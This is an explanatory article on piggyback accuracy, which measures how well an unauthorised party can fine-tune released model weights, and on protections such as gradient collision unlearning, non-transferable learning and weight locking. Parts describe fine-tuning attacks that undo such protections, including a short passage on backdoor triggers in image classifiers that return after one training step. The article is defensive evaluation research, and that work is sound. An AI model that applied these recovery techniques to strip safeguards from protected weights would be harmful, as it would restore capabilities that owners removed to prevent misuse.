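# Testing how much a released model's weights help an unauthorised fine-tuner

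## What the test is for

Piggyback accuracy measures how well a stranger can fine-tune a published neural network for a task its owner never agreed to. The tester fine-tunes the network on training data for that task and records its accuracy on separate test data. Koh, Shon and colleagues introduced the measure in *Disposable Transfer Learning for Selective Source Task Unlearning* (2023) to check whether they had removed knowledge from an image classifier before publishing it. Researchers now run similar tests, mostly under other names, on open-weight language models, whose weights anyone can download.

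### Pre-training and fine-tuning

A neural network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts to reduce the network's error on examples. Training from random weights takes a great many examples, so developers usually train a network on a large dataset first, then adapt it to a particular task for which they have far fewer labelled examples. Jiang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Transferability in Deep Learning*, call these two stages pre-training and adaptation. The common way to adapt a network is fine-tuning, which continues training on the new data, starting from the pre-trained weights.

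The feature extractor of an image classifier, which is nearly all of the network, turns a picture into a list of numbers describing it. The output layer then turns those numbers into a score for each class. Since the output layer fits only the classes of the old task, a fine-tuner normally discards it. The recipe in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) is to copy everything except the output layer, train a new output layer from scratch, and adjust the copied layers in smaller steps. A variant that takes less computation freezes the copied layers and trains only the new one.

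Fine-tuning works because much of what a network learns is not specific to its first task. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, described how the first layers of image networks learn to detect edges and blobs of colour whatever the dataset, while the last layers are specific to the task. A fine-tuner therefore needs no labelled examples to teach the network to detect edges. Transferred features became less useful as the old and new tasks grew less similar, but even features from a very different task could work better than random ones.

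Two further explanations are compatible with each other. Jiang and colleagues treat pre-training as a learned bias that narrows the range of solutions fine-tuning is likely to reach, so a few hundred or a few thousand examples can be enough to pick out a good one. In *Towards Understanding the Transferability of Deep Representations*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2019) studied the training process and found that pre-trained weights keep the gradients, the signals that determine how each weight changes, at a stable size. They also found that the benefit depends on how similar the pre-training and fine-tuning tasks are in their inputs and labels.

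The saving in data can be large. Koh and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a small standard image network, on 1% of the CIFAR-10 dataset, or 500 small photographs in ten classes. The network reached 35.12% accuracy when it started from random weights, and 70.93% when it started from weights pre-trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes.

### The owner and the stranger

Suppose the large dataset is private. Koh and colleagues cite JFT-300M, an image collection available only inside Google, and a Facebook collection of Instagram images. The owner pre-trains a network on such data, adapts it to one permitted task and publishes the adapted network, but does not release the data or the original network. A stranger then downloads the published network and fine-tunes it for a different task.

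Withholding the original network and releasing only an adapted version does little to hinder an unauthorised fine-tuner. Adaptation on a small dataset changes the weights only slightly, so the released network keeps most of what it learned from the private data. Koh and colleagues took a network they had pre-trained on CIFAR-100 and adapted to 500 CIFAR-10 images, then fine-tuned it on a tenth of the training images in STL-10. It reached 65.25% accuracy, compared with 63.45% when they fine-tuned the original CIFAR-100 network directly on the same amount of STL-10 data and 39.58% when they trained from random weights. The adapted network was therefore about as good a starting point as the original, though some of the benefit may have come from CIFAR-10, which, like STL-10, shows animals and vehicles.

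An unauthorised fine-tuner can do almost anything to a released model. They hold every weight, choose their own data and training settings, and can remove or rebuild parts of the network. Filters on the model's inputs and outputs do not prevent this, as *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) points out, because the attacker is changing the model itself. In *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) also assume that the attacker knows how the protection works and lacks only the private information used to build it. The only limit they set is on compute. An attacker with enough compute to pre-train an equivalent model, or to train a copy from the released model's outputs, does not need to fine-tune the protected weights, so protecting those weights cannot stop them.

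### Two reasons to object

One reason for the test is financial. Pre-trained weights require a large investment in data, compute and engineering, and Sakamoto and colleagues note that others can often adapt them for a fraction of that cost. A licence gives the owner a legal claim but no technical means of enforcing it. Koh and colleagues describe free riders who could use somebody else's pre-training to launch a competing product.

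The other reason is the risk of harm. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson and Mitchell, 2022) argues that open models lower the cost of building harmful systems as well as useful ones, and that the main policy tools, restricted access and export controls, need to be combined with technical methods. *SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of classifiers that infer a person's sexual orientation and image generators that produce sexually explicit or violent pictures. For language models, the worry has moved to weapons and hacking. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) is concerned with knowledge that could enable biological, chemical or cyber misuse.

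The two motives call for somewhat different tests. An owner worried about free riders wants to block every unlicensed use but can't list them all in advance, so the tester has to try several unrelated tasks. An owner worried about misuse can usually name the domain, and Deng and colleagues assume that the defender can even collect samples from it. The comparison with training from random weights also has different implications for each motive. If the released weights give no advantage over training from random weights, a free rider has no reason to take them. Someone intent on harm wants a system that works, so removing the advantage doesn't stop them if training from random weights is affordable and the result is good enough.

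### The protections under test

Owners can treat a model in several ways. Koh and colleagues unlearn the source task by training the adapted network further, so that it loses what it learned from the private data but keeps its skill at the permitted task. Non-transferable learning trains a network to do well on one kind of data and badly on another. Non-fine-tunable learning, which Deng and colleagues introduced with their SOPHON method, aims to keep performance on the forbidden task poor even after an attacker has fine-tuned for it. Weight locking increases the resources needed to adapt a model to any task while leaving ordinary use intact. Sakamoto and colleagues require a locked model to multiply the resources needed to reach a given performance by a factor greater than one, and they accept that harmless users who want to fine-tune will need more resources too.

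*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) uses "locking" in an older sense, for schemes in which a model works properly only for someone who holds a secret key. Those schemes control who may run the model, which is separate from how easily someone with working weights can retrain them.

### Why the test has to fine-tune

Non-transferable learning shows what goes wrong without fine-tuning. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Transferable Learning*, split the network into a feature extractor and a classifier and trained both to minimise

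L = L_S − min(β, α · L_A · L_dis).

Here L_S is the error on permitted data and L_A is the error on forbidden data. L_dis measures how far apart the feature extractor places the two kinds of data, up to a cap. Training lowers L_S and, because of the minus sign, raises L_A and L_dis. The constant α (0.1 in the experiments) scales the forbidden term, and β (1.0) keeps that term from dominating the loss.

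The method did well by its own measure. Wang and colleagues tested it on every pairing of five collections of handwritten, printed and photographed digits. Accuracy on the forbidden collection fell to around 10% in most pairs, about the same as guessing among ten digits, and accuracy on the permitted collection barely changed. The largest drop in accuracy on the forbidden collection was from 97.0% to 11.7%.

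All of those figures describe the network as released. Wang and colleagues tested robustness only against six procedures for removing watermarks, the hidden marks that let an owner prove a model is theirs. They stamped a faint patch on images and treated the stamped images as the forbidden data. With CIFAR-10, accuracy on stamped images was 14.8% before the removal attempts and between 12.9% and 15.0% after them. This is reasonable evidence that an owner could still recognise the model, but the test did not cover a stranger who trains it on correctly labelled examples of the forbidden task. Wang and colleagues added L_dis partly because a few labelled samples could easily repair a network in which only the classifier had changed, but they did not check whether L_dis prevented the repair.

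Deng and colleagues tested whether non-transferable learning hinders fine-tuning. They pre-trained a network on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of the large ImageNet photograph collection, and applied the treatment with CIFAR-10 as the forbidden data. The treated network scored 10.3% on CIFAR-10 at release. Twenty passes of fine-tuning over the whole network raised this to 84.4% with the old last layer kept, and to 86.7% with that layer reset. The untreated network reached 84.8% and 85.1% under the same two procedures, so the treatment put the attacker at essentially no disadvantage. A network trained from random weights reached 62.7%.

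A weaker attack gave a more mixed result. In *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning*, Hong, Xiang and Liu (2025) allowed the attacker only a tenth of the training set and used an older type of network, with CIFAR-10 and STL-10 as the two domains. The best of four fine-tuning procedures raised the non-transferable network's accuracy on the forbidden data from 9.9% to 37.8%. An ordinary network trained only on the permitted domain scored 65.7% on the forbidden one without fine-tuning, so the attack undid only part of the damage. None of the five protections in their benchmark fully resisted fine-tuning on forbidden data, and their survey found that most earlier papers on non-transferable learning, including Wang and colleagues', did not address this attack.

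Accuracy at release misleads mainly because a treatment can ruin a model's classification layer while leaving its feature extractor intact. Measured accuracy then collapses, but a fine-tuner who was going to replace the classification layer anyway has lost nothing. Koh and colleagues observed this when they tried to judge unlearning by accuracy on the source task, so they turned to a measure that retrains the network.

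An owner cannot replace the fine-tuning test with a calculation of how much information about the unwanted material the weights still hold. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that this calculation cannot by itself guarantee slow recovery. The same function can be written with different weights, and rewriting it changes how fast the model trains but leaves the information unchanged. They constructed a case in which both of the information measures they studied are zero, yet the model recovers the removed ability in a single training step.

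So the tester has to fine-tune the model, and the result will depend on how they do it. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports that protected language models became more harmful when the attacker raised the learning rate or trained for 20 epochs (passes over the data), and that current defences do not protect evenly across settings. A piggyback accuracy is hard to interpret without a description of the fine-tuning that produced it.

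### Vocabulary

The literature has no settled terms. "Target" is the most confusing, because it can mean either the task the owner wants the model to do or the task the owner wants to prevent.

| Work | "Source" | "Target" | Name for the unauthorised task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues | the first training task, which the owner wants the model to forget | the permitted task | piggyback task |
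| Wang and colleagues; Hong and colleagues | the permitted domain | the forbidden domain | target domain |
| Deng and colleagues | the original domain, which is also the permitted one | any task someone adapts a model to | restricted domain |
| Glarou and Jaggi | not a term of theirs | the capability to suppress | target domain |

One set of names avoids the trouble. The *source task* and *source data* are what the owner first trained the model on, and whose benefit the owner wants to keep. The *permitted task* is the job the released model is meant to do. In Koh and colleagues' setting these are different tasks, while in Deng and colleagues' they are the same one. The *piggyback task* is whatever an unauthorised party fine-tunes the model for, and *piggyback accuracy* is the test accuracy on it after fine-tuning on its training data. (The name has no connection with the method of Mallya,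 Davis and Lazebnik (2018), in *Piggyback*, which adds tasks to a fixed network by switching some of its weights off.)

The *protected model* has received the treatment meant to stop reuse, and the *unprotected model* is the same release without it. The *from-scratch baseline* is the accuracy of the same architecture trained on the same piggyback data from random weights. The *transfer gain* is piggyback accuracy minus this baseline, with data and budget held equal. The *retained share* is the protected model's transfer gain divided by the unprotected model's. In Deng and colleagues' test of non-transferable learning with the old last layer kept, the gains are 84.4 − 62.7 = 21.7 points for the protected model and 84.8 − 62.7 = 22.1 points for the unprotected one, so the retained share is 98%. With the last layer reset, the share is 107%, which means the protected weights were slightly more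 useful to the attacker than the unprotected ones.

The *sampling ratio* is the fraction of a dataset's training images that the fine-tuner receives. *Full fine-tuning* updates all the weights, and *linear probing* trains only a new last layer on frozen features. The *fine-tuning budget* is the data, training steps, compute and search over settings that the tester allows. The *cost to threshold* is the amount of data, steps or compute the fine-tuner needs to reach a fixed level of performance.

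## The piggyback accuracy protocol, step by step

Koh and colleagues devised piggyback accuracy as part of a scheme they call disposable transfer learning. Their experiments have five stages: pre-train a network on the source data, fine-tune it on the permitted task, dispose of the source knowledge, fine-tune the result on each piggyback dataset, and measure accuracy on that dataset's test images. The owner carries out the first three stages, which make up disposable transfer learning. The tester then acts as the unauthorised fine-tuner for the last two.

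### Pre-training and adaptation

Koh and colleagues used ResNet-18 throughout, with three pairs of source and permitted task:

- CIFAR-100 as the source and CIFAR-10-1% as the permitted task
- CIFAR-100 and STL-10-10%
- TinyImageNet, a 200-class collection of small photographs, and CIFAR-100-10%

The suffix in a dataset's name is the sampling ratio, so CIFAR-10-1% is a random 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, with equal numbers from each class. The permitted datasets are deliberately small so that pre-training would make a large difference.

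They trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights after each small batch of images. The learning rate sets the size of the adjustments and fell along a cosine curve during each stage. Momentum was 0.9 and weight decay 0.0001. The other settings come from the supplement to the paper, *Disposable Transfer Learning for Source Task Unlearning*. For the first pair they were:

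| Stage | Training data | Epochs | Initial learning rate | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | all of CIFAR-100 | 90 | 0.05 | 128 |
| Adaptation | CIFAR-10-1% | 30 | 0.01 | 64 |
| Disposal | all of CIFAR-100 | 90 | 0.05 | 128 |
| Piggyback fine-tuning | each piggyback subset | 30 | 0.01 | 64 |

Each task has its own classification layer on top of a shared feature extractor. The unprotected model is the network after adaptation to CIFAR-10. Adaptation leaves the CIFAR-100 layer in place, so the owner can still measure accuracy on the source task, CIFAR-100. That accuracy was 71.54% after pre-training and 67.46% after adaptation, so most of the source knowledge was still usable.

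### Disposing of the source knowledge

The owner then continues to train the adapted network, minimising

L(θ) = (1 − λ) · L_retain(θ) + λ · L_unlearn(θ).

Here θ is all the weights, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the balance between keeping the permitted task and losing the source task.

The retaining loss uses knowledge distillation, which trains one network to reproduce another's outputs. The owner keeps a frozen copy of the adapted network, runs the same images through both networks and penalises the difference between their predicted probabilities. These images come from the source dataset, because a network trained this way on only 500 permitted-task images might overfit them. The copy's predictions replace labels, so the images need no CIFAR-10 labels. Koh and colleagues also tried distillation on the permitted-task images and two methods that train on the true labels. Both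 forms of distillation preserved more permitted-task accuracy than the label-based methods at the same piggyback accuracy.

Disposal takes as many passes over the source data as pre-training did, and the owner must still have that data. Distilling the adapted network into a new one with random weights would take less computation, and the new network would have no source knowledge to remove. Koh and colleagues tried this, but the new network reached only about 39% on the permitted task, compared with 70.93% for the adapted network and 35.12% for one trained from scratch on the 500 images. Most of the adapted network's skill at the permitted task depended on the features the owner wanted to remove.

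### Gradient collision loss

Koh and colleagues propose gradient collision loss for the unlearning term. It is meant to make the network hard to train by arranging its weights so that learning from one source image does not help with the others.

Take two source images, m and n, and write ℓ_m and ℓ_n for the network's loss on each. The gradient ∇ℓ_m is a list with one number per weight, giving the rate at which ℓ_m changes as that weight increases. One step of gradient descent on image m, with learning rate η, changes the weights by

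Δθ = −η ∇ℓ_m(θ).

For a small step, the first-order Taylor expansion approximates the resulting change in the loss on image n as the dot product of n's gradient with the change in the weights:

Δℓ_n ≈ ∇ℓ_n(θ) · Δθ = −η ∇ℓ_m(θ) · ∇ℓ_n(θ).

If the two gradients point in broadly similar directions, their dot product is positive and a step on m also lowers the loss on n. If they are perpendicular, the step doesn't change the loss on n, and if they point in opposing directions, the step raises it. With a learning rate of 0.01, one step on m lowers the loss on n by about 0.05 if the dot product is 5, and raises it by the same amount if the dot product is −5.

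The expansion was not new. *Stiffness* (2019) used it to study how a training step on one example affects the loss on another, and *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) uses it to analyse when a step that preserves wanted data also undoes forgetting. Koh and colleagues turned the dot product into something to minimise. Their loss is its average over every pair of the N source images:

L_gc = (1 / C(N, 2)) · Σ ∇ℓ_m(θ) · ∇ℓ_n(θ), summed over all pairs m ≠ n,

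where C(N, 2) is the number of pairs.

CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images, which make about 1.25 billion pairs, far too many to compute at every step. Instead, they split each batch into four chunks, averaged the gradient within each chunk and used the six pairs of chunks. Minimising a function of gradients requires second derivatives, which would normally take a lot of computation. They rearranged the calculation so that the computation grows in proportion to the number of chunks instead of its square. Each step then needs one additional backward pass, which takes about as much computation as the ordinary one.

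The derivation gives a reason to expect slower relearning but doesn't guarantee it. It covers one small step away from the released weights, using source images, while a fine-tuner takes hundreds of steps and may use entirely different images. It is also incomplete to describe the gradients only as turning away from one another, because their dot product also shrinks when they get shorter, whatever their directions. Koh and colleagues tested a version that used only the angle between the gradients. It did worse than all three rival losses, so shortening the gradients must account for a good part of the effect.

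The gradient collision loss also has side effects. In an extreme test, Koh and colleagues used CIFAR-100 as both source and permitted task and added gradient collision to ordinary training. Training accuracy stayed at 100%, but test accuracy fell from 76.13% to 72.18% at λ = 0.10 and to 71.12% at λ = 0.15. Curvature, a measure of how sharply the loss gradient changes as the weights move, rose from 66.2 to 226.2 and 314.4 at the same two settings. High curvature can make training unstable at a learning rate that would otherwise work well. If some of the protection comes from this instability, a fine-tuner might recover part of the lost accuracy just by choosing another learning rate.

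Koh and colleagues compared gradient collision with three simpler unlearning losses, which they took from *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (2019), an early paper on making networks forget:

- *Random labels* trains the network on source images with randomly assigned classes.
- *Uniform output* trains it to give every source class the same probability.
- *Negative cross-entropy* reverses ordinary training and raises the loss on the correct source labels.

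The value of λ was chosen separately for each loss so that the protected models had similar accuracy on the permitted task. For the first pair, λ was 0.3 for gradient collision, 0.9 for random labels and uniform output, and 0.975 for negative cross-entropy.

### Fine-tuning and scoring

The formal definition of piggyback accuracy has two parts. Starting from released weights θ_0, the tester trains on the training split of a piggyback dataset D_p:

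θ_pl = TRAIN_A(θ_0, L(θ; D_p^train)).

The piggyback accuracy of θ_0, written Acc_pl(θ_0), is the accuracy of θ_pl on the test images of the same task. The subscript A stands for the training scheme, including the optimiser and learning-rate schedule, so each piggyback accuracy is specific to one dataset and one scheme.

Koh and colleagues computed piggyback accuracy for both the unprotected and the protected models. For the first pair they used three piggyback datasets. CIFAR-100-10% contains 5,000 images from the source task, so it tests how easily a stranger could recover what the owner removed. STL-10-10% and SVHN-1% are new tasks, the latter using photographs of house-number digits. Because the datasets differ in size, thirty epochs at a batch size of 64 comes to about 240 updates on the 500 images of STL-10-10% and nearly 2,400 on CIFAR-100-10%.

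The results below use CIFAR-100 as the source and CIFAR-10-1% as the permitted task. All figures are percentages, and the last three columns are piggyback accuracies.

| Starting network | Source accuracy | Permitted-task accuracy | CIFAR-100-10% | STL-10-10% | SVHN-1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.00 | 8.53 | 25.75 | 39.58 | 22.40 |
| Pre-trained, not adapted | 71.54 | 11.41 | 68.20 | 63.45 | 60.82 |
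| Trained on the permitted task only | 1.22 | 35.12 | 27.67 | 41.90 | 31.33 |
| Unprotected | 67.46 | 70.93 | 68.10 | 65.25 | 61.97 |
| Random labels | 1.64 | 69.00 | 53.94 | 62.25 | 65.98 |
| Uniform output | 2.74 | 71.41 | 55.06 | 64.08 | 69.63 |
| Negative cross-entropy | 0.02 | 71.17 | 60.92 | 65.16 | 71.10 |
| Gradient collision | 2.41 | 68.96 | 43.57 | 57.78 | 55.87 |

Gradient collision had its largest effect on the source task, where it cut piggyback accuracy on CIFAR-100-10% from 68.10% to 43.57%. The next best method, random labels, cut it to 53.94%. The reduction from gradient collision was much smaller on the new tasks, at 7.47 points on STL-10-10% and 6.10 on SVHN-1%. The protected weights were still a far better starting point than random ones on all three datasets. With the roughly 700 labelled photographs of house numbers in SVHN-1%, an unauthorised fine-tuner would reach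 55.87% from the protected model and 22.40% from scratch.

On SVHN-1%, all three rival losses produced a higher piggyback accuracy than the unprotected model's 61.97%, and negative cross-entropy raised it by more than nine points. The same thing happened with the second pair, where the rivals reached between 67.22% and 70.47% against 60.82% for the unprotected model, so the increase is probably not a fluke of one run. Koh and colleagues do not explain it. The disposal stage, with its 90 extra epochs on the source images, may improve the features for this task regardless of the unlearning loss. A tester could check this by running the stage with λ set to zero.

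With the second pair, gradient collision again did best on every piggyback dataset. It reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100-10% from 68.15% to 45.16%, while the best rival reduced it to 55.67%. Its lead was much narrower with the third pair. On TinyImageNet-6%, which was drawn from the source dataset, accuracy was 39.12% for the unprotected model, 26.40% with gradient collision and 27.20% with negative cross-entropy. Gradient collision led the best rival by 1.4 points on STL-10-10% and by 3.2 points on CIFAR-10-1%. It did best with all three pairs, but its lead was large only where CIFAR-100 was the source.

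### Why source accuracy cannot replace the test

A simpler check would be to measure the protected model's accuracy on the source task without any fine-tuning. By that standard, all four treatments succeeded, reducing source accuracy from 67.46% to below 3%, compared with 1% for random guessing among a hundred classes.

But a drop like this can come from a ruined classification layer above intact features, as with non-transferable learning. The permitted task does not suffer because it has its own classification layer. Koh and colleagues call this last-layer fooling. The models treated with uniform output and gradient collision had nearly the same source accuracy, 2.74% and 2.41%. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-100-10%, they recovered to 55.06% and 43.57%, a gap of more than eleven points that could not be predicted from source accuracy.

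The model trained with negative cross-entropy had the lowest source accuracy of all, 0.02%, and the highest piggyback accuracy of the four treated models on all three datasets. A network with no information about the classes would be right about 1% of the time by chance, so one that is almost never right must be using information about the correct class to avoid it. The supplement explains that this loss is easy to satisfy because cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class, grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Changing a few neurons near the output is enough to make it very large.

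Freezing the source classification layer during disposal does not solve the problem. When Koh and colleagues tried it, the three rival losses performed about as before. They conclude that the losses instead damage the few layers just below the frozen one. This fits the piggyback results, but they inferred it from accuracy and did not directly measure which layers changed.

They also varied λ for all four losses and compared source accuracy with piggyback accuracy across the resulting models. The Spearman rank correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite orderings to 1 for identical ones, was −0.505. An owner who picked the model with the lowest source accuracy would therefore have tended to pick one that was easier to piggyback on. The exact figure calls for some caution because nearly all these models had source accuracies between 0 and 2.5%, and because the correlation pools four methods,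 one of which had slightly higher source accuracy and lower piggyback accuracy. The result shows that source accuracy is a bad way to choose among treated models, but the two measures do not move in opposite directions in general, since the unprotected model is high on both.

Later research on machine unlearning, the removal of particular data or classes from a trained model, has found the same failure. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) made a ResNet-18 forget one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Training on random labels reduced accuracy on that class to zero, whether they updated the whole network or only its last layer. When they updated the whole network and then trained a new last layer on the frozen features, accuracy on the class returned to 92.49%, close to the original 94.02%. The same probe reached 77.35% on a network that had never seen the class. High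 accuracy after retraining therefore does not prove that knowledge survived, because features learned from other classes can be enough.

*Are We Truly Forgetting?* (Kim, Cha and Kim, 2025) worked at a larger scale, removing 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes from a ResNet-50. Every method tested left features closer to the original network's than to those of a network retrained without the 100 classes. Updating only the final layer often gave nearly the same accuracy scores as updating the whole network. Forgetting some classes is a different problem from disposing of a whole source task, but in both, a method can score well on accuracy by changing the final layer and leaving the features largely intact.

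Measuring a model's outputs cannot show whether its hidden layers still contain the features it appears to have forgotten. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Forgetting by Rewriting* with a simple construction. They add the original model's features to a hidden layer of any model that appears to have forgotten, and connect them to the output with weights of zero. The outputs stay the same for every possible input, and so does every score computed from them, yet a new classification layer can use all the old features. This argument does not apply to piggyback accuracy, because the fine-tuner retrains the connections.

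The same authors demonstrated the problem with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes an image classifier give an attacker's chosen answer. Editing either the last layer or a middle layer of a ResNet-18 reduced the success rate of three kinds of trigger to between 1.5% and 7.8%. After an edit to the last layer, a single training step on 120 clean images and 8 poisoned ones brought the rate back to between 76% and 100%. An edit to a middle layer took five steps to undo. One step left a clean model's rate at 1 to 2%, so the edited model had kept the trigger rather than learning it afresh.

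### Membership inference as an alternative

A membership inference attack predicts whether a particular example was in a model's training data. Researchers often use it to judge unlearning, reasoning that a model that has unlearned its source images should respond to them as it does to any others. An attack that does no better than guessing scores 50%.

Koh and colleagues attacked the models from their first pair in four ways, using the weights and gradients as well as the outputs. Average attack accuracy was 64.84% on the unprotected model. It fell to 50.44% with gradient collision, 50.80% with random labels, 51.32% with uniform output and 52.40% with negative cross-entropy. The models rank in the same order by piggyback accuracy on CIFAR-100-10%, so the two checks are consistent.

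The attacks are much less informative, however, because their four averages span two percentage points, while the piggyback accuracies span seventeen. A network with random weights, which has no training data to reveal, scored between 50.46% and 50.66% under the same attacks. By this measure the random-labels model had forgotten almost everything, yet it relearned CIFAR-100 to 53.94% and was a better starting point for SVHN than the unprotected model. The attack that best separated the models targeted intermediate features and gradients, and it reached 56.93% on the negative cross-entropy model and 50.52% on the gradient collision model. Koh and colleagues take this as evidence that their loss changes the hidden layers while the others mostly disturb the output.

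An attack must also work on the unprotected model for its failure on a protected one to be informative. In the supplement, an attack based on the outputs of the last two layers scored only 51.65% on the unprotected model, so its scores of 50.5 to 51.1% on the treated models are not evidence for or against forgetting.

Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning*, showed that the check can mislead badly. They froze the feature extractor of a ResNet-18 and retrained only the last layer to stop predicting one CIFAR-10 class, which took 6.2 seconds. This beat five published unlearning methods on membership inference, although the features were unchanged. They then gave several treated networks new last layers, trained on 2% of the data. Some networks recovered more than 82% accuracy on the forgotten class, while a network retrained without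 that class reached at most 41%.

Stronger attacks would help measure privacy. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) found that common attacks that treat every example alike overestimate how much privacy unlearning provides, and that attacks tailored to individual examples do much better. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) also found that average-case attacks underestimate leakage, and it treats privacy and the success of unlearning as separate quantities. But a free rider does not need to know which photographs the owner used. Even if no attack could identify any of them, the model could still have excellent features, so an owner who cares about both privacy and reuse needs both tests.

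### How firm the numbers are

Koh and colleagues acknowledge that they used only small to medium-sized datasets and models. Every protected model was a ResNet-18, most of the images were about 32 pixels square, and all the tasks were classification. The results show that the protocol can distinguish between treatments in that setting, but they don't show how well gradient collision would work on a modern image model, let alone a language model.

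The piggyback tables give a single figure for each model, with no spread across random seeds, whereas the membership inference results are averages over 20 runs with standard deviations. A drop of 24.53 points is very unlikely to be noise, but the 0.8-point lead on TinyImageNet-6% could be. The from-scratch baseline also varied between experiments. Training from random weights gave 39.58% on STL-10-10% and 35.12% on CIFAR-10-1% in the CIFAR-100 experiments, but 35.91% and 30.72% in the TinyImageNet ones. The batch size for piggyback fine-tuning was 64 in the CIFAR-100 experiments and 128 in the TinyImageNet ones, which may explain the gap. A change of about four points with the same architecture and sampling ratio is larger than many of the differences between the rival losses.

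One reference value is also inconsistent. For the first pair, the unprotected model's accuracy on STL-10-10% is 65.25% in the main results but 53.28% in the table for the experiment that distilled into a randomly initialised network. That table reports a drop of 10.32 points, which puts the distilled network's accuracy at 42.96%. This is close to the 41.90% of the network trained only on the permitted task, as one would expect of a network with almost no source knowledge, so 42.96% is probably right and 53.28% probably wrong. Measured from 65.25%, the drop would be 22.29 points, more than twice the published figure. The gradient collision results all use 65.25% and are unaffected.

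## Choosing the piggyback datasets and their size

A tester can fine-tune the released model on part of the source data to see whether the removed knowledge comes back, or on a new task to see how useful the weights are as a starting point for other work. The new task is usually closer to the real threat, because an unauthorised fine-tuner rarely has the owner's private images.

### Why one dataset is not enough

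The same protection can look strong on one dataset and weak on another. The table shows the effect of gradient collision with CIFAR-100 as the source task and CIFAR-10-1% as the permitted task. The gains and shares are calculated from the accuracies in *Disposable Transfer Learning for Source Task Unlearning*.

| Piggyback dataset | From-scratch baseline (%) | Unprotected transfer gain (points) | Protected transfer gain (points) | Retained share |
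|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100-10% (source data) | 25.75 | 42.35 | 17.82 | 42% |
| STL-10-10% (new task) | 39.58 | 25.67 | 18.20 | 71% |
| SVHN-1% (new task) | 22.40 | 39.57 | 33.47 | 85% |

The treatment removed more than half of the transfer gain on the source data, but someone fine-tuning the same weights to read house numbers would still get 85% of the gain.

The piggyback dataset can also change which treatment looks best. With STL-10-10% as the permitted task, negative cross-entropy had the highest piggyback accuracy of the three losses on SVHN-1%, at 70.47% against about 67.2% for the other two. On CIFAR-10-1% it had the lowest, at 67.97% against 69.57% and 70.21%. These gaps are small and come from single runs, but an owner who compared the losses on only one of these datasets could easily pick the wrong one.

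### Closeness to the source

Even a perfect removal may barely lower accuracy on a piggyback task that has little to do with the removed knowledge. Kim and colleagues retrained a ResNet-50 without 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, which is as complete a removal as possible. They then gave each image in three other datasets the most common label among the five labelled images with the most similar features. Leaving out the 100 classes lowered accuracy by 3.0 points on Office-Home (household and office objects), 6.5 on CUB (200 bird species) and 2.0 on DomainNet (photographs, sketches, paintings and clip art). The network had evidently learned most of the same features from the remaining 900 classes.

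To fix this, they removed the classes most similar to the new task. They averaged the network's features over the images in each class and used the angle between these averages to find the closest ImageNet classes. For Office-Home, which has 65 classes, they took the nearest matches and the next 35, for a total of 100. The original and retrained networks now differed more, which made incomplete removal easier to detect. A tester can't usually choose what the owner removes, but can use the same calculation to find piggyback classes close to it. Using close classes matters most when the owner wants to remove only part of the source knowledge.

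Closeness also affects how much an unprotected model helps. In *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark*, Zhai, Puigcerver and colleagues (2019) assembled 19 varied image tasks, known as VTAB. They compared a ResNet-50 trained from random weights with one pre-trained on ImageNet, after searching extensively for good training settings for both. The table gives some of their results.

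| Task | From scratch, 1,000 labels (%) | Gain from pre-training, 1,000 labels (points) | Gain from pre-training, full dataset (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets (cat and dog breeds) | 48.0 | +42.4 | +21.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.4 | +28.5 | +5.6 |
| Resisc45 (aerial scenes) | 59.5 | +22.5 | +1.8 |
| SVHN | 82.5 | +4.5 | +0.5 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 91.5 | +4.3 | 0.0 |
| Camelyon (tumour detection in tissue) | 77.0 | +3.2 | −3.9 |
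| SmallNORB (camera elevation) | 79.1 | −21.3 | +4.5 |
| Mean of all 19 tasks | 59.2 | +12.0 | +4.7 |

The largest gains were on photographs of animals and everyday objects, which resemble those in ImageNet. With 1,000 labels, pre-training made the network much worse at judging the height of the camera above a toy. If a protected model had no transfer gain on that task, this would not show that the protection works, because an unprotected model has none either.

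### Overlap with the permitted task

STL-10 and CIFAR-10 share nine of their ten classes; STL-10 has monkeys where CIFAR-10 has frogs. In the experiments with CIFAR-10 as the permitted task, the owner wanted the model to keep telling those nine classes apart. A protected model that does this well will probably also be a good starting point for STL-10, even if the owner has removed everything else.

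How much the overlap contributed is unclear. A network trained only on the 500 CIFAR-10 images beat the from-scratch baseline on STL-10-10% by just 2.3 points. But that network was only about half as accurate on CIFAR-10 as the released models, so the comparison probably understates how much a good CIFAR-10 classifier would help. The same network beat the baseline on SVHN-1% by 8.9 points, although house numbers share no classes with CIFAR-10, so comparing class lists is only a rough check. Gradient collision reduced piggyback accuracy by similar amounts on STL-10 and SVHN, so overlap is unlikely to be the main reason the method protected less well on new tasks than on the source data.

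For a cleaner result, the tester can drop the shared classes or choose a task that has none. They should also check for shared images. The pictures in STL-10 and TinyImageNet all come from ImageNet, so when TinyImageNet is the source, a test on STL-10 may include pictures the network was trained on.

### Difficulty

When a task is easy to learn from random weights, the released weights can add little gain for the test to detect. On EuroSAT, the from-scratch network reached 91.5% with 1,000 labels, so no starting weights could have improved on it by more than 8.5 points.

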